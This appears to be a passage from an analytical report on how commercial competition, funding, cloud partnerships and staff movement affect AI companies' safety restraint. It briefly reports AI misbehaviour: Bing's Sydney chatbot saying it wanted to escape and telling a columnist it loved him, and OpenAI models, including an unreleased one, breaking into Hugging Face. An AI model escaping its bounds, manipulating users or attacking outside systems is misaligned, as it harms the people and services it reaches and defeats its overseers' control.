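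How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One person told Fortune that the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% every year for four years or 5% a year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%. That is below even the lower reading, but the percentages may be shares of different totals. The promise covered the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that total had since doubled, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, which is close to 5%. The team's refused requests for chips are stronger evidence of a broken promise than the percentages.

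The reports are consistent with products crowding out safety research, but office politics could also have contributed. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and was rarely seen after Altman returned, so the team had lost its most powerful advocate. Scarce computing is the better explanation if OpenAI's leaders were already refusing the team's requests before that November, but the board crisis may have mattered more if the refusals began afterward.

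The promise also failed to protect the team because outsiders could not check it. OpenAI published the 20% figure but no schedule, and only people inside the company could see how many chips the researchers received.

### Gulf money

The price of computing can also change whose money a company will accept. In 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investors in the Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that taking their money would "enrich dictators." The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that WIRED obtained the message. Anthropic had earlier turned down money from Saudi Arabia, according to The American Bazaar.

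Refusing such money is a restraint if it is meant to keep authoritarian governments from gaining wealth or influence through powerful AI. Amodei had previously argued that democracies need to set the terms on which such AI arrives. In the message, he called the new policy "a real downside" and wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." He said Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive, and added that it was hard to run a business on a rule that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success."

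This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because Amodei was writing to his own staff and admitted that the decision conflicted with something he valued. He did have a reason to describe it as forced, since some employees were likely to object. Anthropic also didn't technically reverse its earlier refusal, which concerned only Saudi Arabia. But it no longer followed the principle behind that refusal, and the main thing that had changed was how much money it needed.

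The message does not mention a weaker safety test or a looser release rule. An investor without voting rights has little direct power over a company's tests or rules, but the company may become reluctant to offend a government whose next payment it is counting on.

### Limits on military use

Military work is the clearest example of business that a rival can take if one company refuses it. Krishan (2026) writes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

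OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024 but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. That November, Meta made an exception to its own ban for US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Max Tegmark, whose institute grades AI companies on safety, told Krishan that the companies dropped the limits "one after the other." That order is consistent with each company following its rivals, but they may all have been responding to the same thing, such as growing demand from the US government or a change of opinion in the industry about working with it. The need to pay for chips is a particularly weak explanation for Google and Meta, which could fund their models with advertising revenue.

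### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also loosened its rules, but not as far as the Defense Department wanted. It signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

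In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion.

The remaining limits were narrow, covering fully autonomous weapons but not AI that helps people choose targets. In March the Washington Post reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. According to Krishan, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even if it had been used in the strike, this would not have broken Anthropic's rules because a human made the final decision.

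One of the government's two responses was to change suppliers, as any dissatisfied customer can. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours, although many of its employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called Altman's public statements on the matter "straight up lies" in a leaked memo and later apologized for its tone.

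The government also used powers that no private customer has. President Trump announced that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The designation also restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

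Losing the contract alone would have done little damage. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the full $200 million was worth roughly four days of sales. The designation threatened much more, because it could affect sales to other customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

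Still, competition made the government's threat more credible. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without the best models. Because OpenAI was ready to sign, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic with much less harm to itself.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude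 was a national security risk. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The two rulings concern different laws, so one does not cancel the other. The August ruling restricts how far officials may go in punishing a company for its position, while the September ruling leaves the Pentagon free to exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. Neither ruling decides whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

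Anthropic kept its two limits, so its restraint did not erode in this dispute. But if critics are right that OpenAI's agreement leaves more room for military use, the work moved to a company with looser rules, just as users leave a careful company for a faster rival in the earlier example.

### Do customers pay for safety?

Claude's rise in the App Store charts after the Pentagon dispute suggests that some customers reward restraint. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

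Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, a C+, and its revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in the third quarter. But this doesn't show that safety brought in the customers. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, said the top three companies might do better on safety because they are the richest or have worked on it the longest.

Customers clearly pay for models that work well. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models were less useful than OpenAI's. Customers also care about price. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

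Customers' demand for quality can give a company a financial reason to delay a launch. One early tester found GPT-6.2 almost unusable for truly complex tasks, and a few more weeks of work on them might have earned OpenAI more than launching earlier did. By contrast, OpenAI held back Astra, the main version of GPT-6, for nearly a month on safety grounds, and Huxiu still credited GPT-6 with helping to lift revenue. The quarter ended four weeks after the launch, so much of that growth may have come before it, but the delay did not visibly drive customers away.

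Customers' demand for quality does less to keep developers from cutting tests for catastrophic risks. A bank that uses a model to write software can discover the model's coding mistakes within days, but it can't easily tell if the developer spent one week or six testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

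## Can cloud partners decide when a model is released?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent chips to AI developers, sell the developers' models to business customers, and build those models into their own products. A delay at OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore hold up a cloud partner's launch.

No public record shows a cloud partner ordering a developer to launch a model or forbidding it to, which would be the clearest evidence of power over releases. There is good evidence that Microsoft once released a model early on its own, by putting OpenAI's GPT-4 into the Bing search engine while OpenAI was still preparing it for launch. The evidence that developers' dependence on cloud partners affects release dates is weaker. Contracts give these partners several ways to apply pressure, but nobody has shown that a partner used them to bring a developer's launch forward.

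### What cloud partners get for their money

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and can compel companies to hand over internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, uses such documents to describe Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The companies supplied information up to September 2024. The staff removed most names to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership a contract term belongs to.

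Cloud partners get shares in the developer or rights to its profits, along with some of its revenue. Much of their investment also comes back to them as payment for computing. Amazon initially invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google invested $2.55 billion and got a commitment of at least $3 billion in cloud spending. One cloud provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing equipment or use it itself. A provider with those options has less to lose if a model is released late.

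Cloud partners also learn things that outsiders don't. One saw weekly figures on the AI company's revenue, and at least one partnership gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. A provider that knows a model is coming can plan its own products around it, but a delay then hurts it more.

One contract directly affects release dates by requiring the models on the partner's cloud to match those the developer sells directly. The FTC's staff concluded that the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a clause can delay a launch if the cloud provider's engineers are late, but the delay would be for commercial rather than safety reasons.

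The clause could also hinder a cautious release. A developer might want to offer a risky model only through its own service for the first month, so that its staff can watch closely for misuse. Under this contract, it would also have to offer the model through the partner's cloud, where it may see less of what customers do.

### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

In December 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Microsoft had just helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive by offering jobs to him and his staff. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the partnership's terms up to January 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* describes the October 2025 agreement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft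 rewrite their deal* covers the changes of April 2026.

| Date | OpenAI's suppliers and sales channels | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is the only cloud supplier | Only Microsoft may sell products based on it |
| March 2021 | No change | OpenAI may also sell some products |
| January 2023 | No change | Exclusive license, with exceptions |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets first refusal on new computing capacity | No change |
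| October 2025 | OpenAI commits to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Access through 2032 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell through any cloud | License through 2032, no longer exclusive |

Until October 2025, the main exception to Microsoft's rights was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI would keep for itself. OpenAI therefore had a reason to reach AGI, or announce that it had, as soon as possible. Microsoft had a reason to get products out before that happened, but little reason to hurry OpenAI toward AGI.

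The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft access to models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, and required an independent panel to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed the AGI clause. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), so neither company gains or loses these payments by arguing about whether a model counts as AGI. There is no report of either company hurrying or delaying a release because of the old clause.

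The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. OpenAI had first told the regulator that Microsoft could not materially influence it. In a later submission, OpenAI described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs," which the published decision leaves blank.

The examples that remain visible concern customers and business partners. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA also found that Microsoft's control of computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI still decided which models to develop, and it told the CMA that it alone divided its resources between research, safety work and products.

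Microsoft could therefore influence where and to whom OpenAI sold a model. The decision contains no example of Microsoft choosing when OpenAI would launch one, but this is weak evidence that it never happened, because the regulator removed a lot of text at the companies' request.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's supply of computing has shrunk since then. In February 2026 Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use a large amount of computing on Amazon's chips. Microsoft objected but did not sue. In April Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

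OpenAI's products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. That exception should stop Microsoft from blocking a launch by being slow. But the news site index.vn pointed out that the companies did not explain whether "first" means by an hour or by a month. A long head start would give Microsoft some say over when other clouds' customers get a new model.

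### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review process in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review by their Deployment Safety Board before its first release or its use in a product. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft nevertheless tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied the claim about GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

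Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was already misbehaving during the test in November 2022. A user in India complained about it months before the problem became widely known, according to Fortune (2023).

OpenAI also objected to the wider launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing.

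Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited set of users on February 7, 2023. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, among other technologies. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, so these users had access to a version of the model five weeks earlier.

Within days, the chatbot alarmed people who talked to it at length. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. It also said that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the conversation part of the learning process.

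Before the end of February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation, because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones. Microsoft then raised the limit slowly as it improved the chatbot, according to Digital Trends. The limit was simple and quick to introduce, so Microsoft could have launched with it.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had assessed the technology thoroughly before release and had built new ways to measure harm. Microsoft did test the chatbot in India before launching it elsewhere, and it started the February launch with a small group. But similar faults appeared in India and again three months later, and a staged release protects people only if the company acts on what it finds. Microsoft also did not disclose the Indian test when the new Bing launched, which Semafor criticized as a failure to meet the company's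 own transparency principle.

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its own launch. Microsoft could use the model in its own product without waiting for OpenAI to finish, because it had a copy, the rights to use it and the computing power to run it. OpenAI's later safety work was still useful, since far more people eventually used the finished model. The known harm from this arrangement was mostly embarrassment, but it would be much riskier with a model that had dangerous skills in biology or hacking.

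Competition is a likely motive. Microsoft had been trying for years to take search users from Google, and GPT-4 offered it an unusual chance. ChatGPT can't have been the original trigger, because Microsoft was testing the chatbot in India before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but ChatGPT's success may have made waiting look riskier.

### Microsoft's ethics team

At the same time, the people at Microsoft whose job was to raise such concerns were losing influence. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and the remaining members lost their jobs in the company-wide layoffs of early 2023.

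Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the October reorganization. In the recording, Microsoft vice president John Montgomery told staff that Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The recording is better evidence of motive than the layoffs, which affected 10,000 people across Microsoft and might have included the team even without this pressure.

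Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it was investing more in such work overall. But the layoffs removed people who worked directly with product teams just as those teams were adding OpenAI's models. It is unknown whether a larger ethics team would have delayed Bing.

### Did a joint review ever delay a launch?

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint safety board had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s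 safety record under the microscope* says that test was one of the red flags that led them to fire him in 2023.

The two unapproved enhancements are the closest known example of the joint review holding something back. However, the board may have rejected them or not reached them yet, and it is unclear whether the review delayed any OpenAI launch. There is no documented case of the joint board delaying a whole model.

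A review by a cloud partner could still be valuable. Microsoft has more customers than OpenAI, a bigger reputation to protect and engineers who know how people misuse software. It also released its Copilot assistants for office work more gradually, first to selected corporate clients in spring 2023 and then more broadly that November. Those early clients were also helping Microsoft improve a commercial product, so caution was probably not the only reason for the wait.

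The Indian test showed that either company could act without the joint board, which was the board's main weakness. The review would have protected users better if OpenAI had controlled access to the model until the board approved its use. OpenAI would then have had to refuse Microsoft early access, which might have been hard because Microsoft was its largest investor and only supplier of computing.

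### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic buys computing from more suppliers than OpenAI did in its early years. Amazon became its main cloud provider in 2023 and its main partner for training models in 2024, while Google supplied money and computing. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company. Anthropic now also rents chips from SpaceX.

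Having several suppliers weakens a threat from any one of them, but only if the others have spare chips. Some developers waited months for AI chips in late 2023, and Amazon said in October 2024 that almost everyone had less computing capacity than they needed. Moving work between clouds also takes time. Software written for Amazon's AI chips does not run on Nvidia's, and OpenAI, which agreed in 2019 to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, was apparently still moving them 17 months later.

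SpaceX has the most obvious conflict of interest, because it owns SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX equal 38% of Anthropic's average monthly spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could end the contract with about three months' notice, which would force Anthropic to replace a lot of computing capacity quickly. There is no report that SpaceX has threatened to do this, and it would lose $15 billion a year in revenue if it did.

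More cloud partners also means more companies waiting for each new model. When only Microsoft's cloud sold OpenAI's models, customers had few other places to buy them. By October 2026 all three of the largest US clouds carried them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). A cloud that gets a new model a week after its rivals can now lose customers to them. The easiest way for the developer to avoid disputes over who gets a model first is to launch on every cloud the same day, but a date that several companies have planned around is harder to move when a safety team asks for more time.

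On balance, having several suppliers probably makes a developer freer to delay a release. A cloud partner that wants a model sooner can do little about it if the developer can buy computing elsewhere. But the total amount a developer owes matters more than the number of suppliers it owes. Anthropic would be under much the same pressure to earn money whether it owed all its commitments to one supplier or to ten.

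### When the supplier owns the developer

Google DeepMind gets its computing from its parent company, Google, which designs its own AI chips and also sells the finished models. Google can influence a release without a contract clause. Its executives can tell staff to move faster, as they did in response to ChatGPT, and researchers who disagree can't take a model to another cloud.

Ownership has one advantage for safety, because the company that chooses the launch date also bears the losses from a bad launch. Alphabet's shares, for example, fell after Bard's first public mistake. But neither that loss nor its advertising revenue kept Google from opening Bard to the public after two reviewers had recommended against it. A developer with an outside cloud supplier can at least refuse the supplier's preferred launch date, provided it can switch to another supplier.

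### When the cloud partner depends on the developer

Cloud partners can also depend on developers. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported on an analysis of Microsoft's filings that August. If the 70% estimate is right, a long release delay at OpenAI could hurt Microsoft badly. But some of that revenue may be OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for computing, which would continue for a while even if OpenAI launched nothing.

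Microsoft has started to protect itself by using its own models. In July 2026 it was using them instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in its apps, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Documents the FTC obtained show that some cloud providers saw their partnerships from the start as a way to learn how to build their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. A cloud partner with a good model of its own has less reason to hurry a developer, but it also becomes another rival that might launch first.

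OpenAI's decisions that summer partly test Microsoft's influence. OpenAI delayed Astra and then abandoned another launch, even though much of Microsoft's AI business depended on OpenAI. No public account describes Microsoft trying to prevent either decision. But Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's existing models, so it had far less reason to object than it would if OpenAI stopped training new ones for a year.

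## Do staff leave cautious companies for faster ones?

A frontier company can switch cloud providers more easily than it can replace the few researchers who know how to direct very large experiments. These researchers also recruit others, so one departure can lead to more, as Axios points out in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). If the best researchers won't stay at a company that holds its models back, its caution may leave it unable to build its next model.

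Staff can weaken a company's restraint in several ways. Builders may leave because the company won't release their work. Safety staff may leave because it moves too fast, which removes the people most likely to ask for a delay. Almost everyone may threaten to leave at once, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman. Only in the first case does a company lose staff because it is cautious.

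### The chatbot Google would not release

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In 2019 or 2020, his colleague Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot as a side project. Shazeer helped move it onto much larger models, and he recalled in a 2023 interview (Shazeer and Wang, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*) that it became an "internal viral sensation." De Freitas later led Meena and LaMDA, the chatbots that Google kept from the public.

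Shazeer and De Freitas wanted Google to demonstrate the technology publicly and build it into the company's voice assistant. Executives refused because they thought the technology fell short of company standards for the "safety and fairness" of AI systems, according to Mogg's *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. They left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play real or fictional characters. Shazeer said there was "too much brand risk" at large companies and that he wanted to "maximally accelerate."

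Character.AI released a public test version in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* described its founders as part of an exodus to AI startups, several led by former Google employees. By July 2023, everyone who wrote the 2017 paper had left Google, according to Advisor Perspectives (2023), though not all of them left over a withheld product.

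It is unclear how much of Google's reluctance came from concern for safety. Google executives testified at a 2023 antitrust trial that the company had moved slowly because AI was dangerous (Alba and Nylen, 2023). The Justice Department argued that Google had held back to protect its search monopoly, and pointed to how fast it launched AI tools once Microsoft entered the race. Both explanations may be right. A company with a very profitable search engine gives up little by withholding a chatbot, so it can maintain high standards until a rival launches one.

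Shazeer chose a product he thought needed less care. He said in 2023 that a chatbot doctor would have to be very careful about false information, "but friends you can do really fast." He wanted to push ahead right away rather than "in 5 years when we solve all the problems." Users were already spending an average of two hours a day on the service.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user, died by suicide in 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a Senate subcommittee that the service had no way to protect him or alert an adult. She also quoted Shazeer as saying that he founded the company to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can." Garcia was suing Character.AI, its founders and Google at the time, so this is one side's account. In January 2026 the companies settled lawsuits over the harm to children, according to Fortune (2026).

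Google's executives may not have foreseen this harm, since Character.AI designed its own product and chose its own audience. But once the builders left, Google's standards no longer applied to their work. Google's restraint had only delayed public access to such chatbots, by about a year.

### What Google paid to get Shazeer back

In August 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion, officially for a license to Character.AI's technology. The startup's co-founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, moved to Google with 30 of its roughly 130 employees, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* (2024) reported that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment. If the license was worth nothing, Google paid about $84 million for each of the 32 people who moved.

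Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped training its own models.

Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who helped bring Shazeer back, said the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications. Google now meant to launch them as soon as possible, according to IBTimes' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. The dates don't support the idea that Google loosened its standards because it lost Shazeer. He left in 2021, and Google kept its chatbots from the public for another year. It began to weaken its reviews in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

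Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quoted statements from him and Altman, neither of which suggested that Google had blocked another product. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures, left Google for Anthropic. Axios reported that top researchers weigh money, computing power and a company's chance of leading the field, but also whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. The wish to release products faster explains Shazeer's first departure much better than his second.

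### Where safety staff go

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that they believed a company could lower the risk from everyone's AI by building its own carefully. Anthropic wrote one of the first safety frameworks, but it also became another competitor, and rumors of its chatbot hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT.

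OpenAI lost more of its safety leaders in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who complained that his team was short of computing power, both left in May. John Schulman, another co-founder, left in August to work on making AI behave as people intend.

All three still work for companies that develop AI. By July 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and Schulman was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of a list of signatories. Willison (2026) placed Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI. Leike went to a company with a stronger reputation for caution, the opposite of the move described in this section's title.

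When safety-minded staff move from faster companies to more cautious ones, the industry can become less careful even if no one gives up safety work. Suppose two companies each employ 30 people who would object to a rushed launch. If 20 move from the faster company to the slower one, the industry still employs 60 such people, but only 10 remain at the company more likely to rush a launch. Managers there will meet less resistance the next time they shorten a test.

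### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the industry was moving too fast. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In a public post he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

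Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process," he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore evidence of how the race felt to an employee, not of a failed safeguard.

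Two of Anthropic's senior researchers publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Because they stayed, they could still object to a particular model from inside the company, which Coxon could no longer do.

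Coxon may have had more influence, at least briefly, by leaving than by staying. Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But that summer's hacking incidents had already alarmed both companies, so it is impossible to say how much of this Coxon caused.

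### Pay and share awards

In 2025 Meta started a contest for researchers that had little to do with how cautious their employers were. Mark Zuckerberg visited candidates at home and hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw Apple's AI models, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Apple did not try to match the offer. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined the company a few months later. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google.

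Pay on this scale makes it hard to tell why people moved. Someone who leaves a cautious company for a faster one at ten times the salary may not care about release dates.

AI companies pay much of this money in shares, which employees usually earn by staying for a set time. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest, or become hers to keep, in equal parts over four years. After one year she owns $1 million and has $3 million left to earn. If a long safety delay then lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $400,000 on paper. She therefore has the same reason as an outside investor to dislike the delay, and she works much closer to the people who decide on it.

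Quitting in protest would cost her the $3 million. Another AI company that wants her badly can make up the loss with its own shares, but a university, a charity or a government agency can't. Share awards therefore give an unhappy employee a reason to move to a rival instead of leaving the industry, which may help explain why so many of OpenAI's safety leaders went on to build AI elsewhere.

Coxon gave up this money. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before they own any shares, and he left two months before that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer. Other researchers who resigned over safety had generally worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares.

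Wealth can also make people more independent. Once an employee's shares have vested and she can sell them, she can afford to object, or to leave for a job that pays far less. Anthropic's stock market listing may therefore give some long-serving staff this independence, while newer colleagues still have most of their shares to earn.

### Staff who want more caution

Amodei argues that competition for staff can make companies safer. He wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, rivals become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail." This is part of Anthropic's "Race to the Top" theory that a successful, careful company pushes others to improve.

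The mechanism is believable because a rival that loses candidates learns what it could change to win them. But Amodei is promoting his own company's strategy, and he doesn't say how many such recruits there were or name a company that changed a practice because of them. Anthropic was also offering shares that later became extremely valuable, and candidates drawn by the shares may prefer to say they joined for its principles.

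Employees have also asked for restraint in public letters. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist the US military's pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI nonetheless kept its agreement with the Pentagon, and Google made its own deal in April. An employer can ignore such a letter if it expects the signers to stay.

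A larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, shortly after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many saw their employers as caught in a collective action problem and acknowledged that no single company could realistically slow down alone.

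| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These counts come from akrolsmir's copy of the list, which had 1,134 names. The total later passed 1,300. Nearly a quarter of those on the July list signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs.

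The letter had support from management, though. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a neutral party to check that everyone did, and executives could support that without delaying any products.

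Mills reported that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a fair objection to the employees who would only withhold new models from the public, since one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

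Shazeer left Google because it would not release his chatbot, whereas these employees feared that their companies would release too much. Mills spoke to about two dozen people, too few to show how common that fear is among thousands of staff. But their accounts make it hard to argue that researchers as a group will leave a company for being careful.

### Has a company loosened a safeguard to keep its staff?

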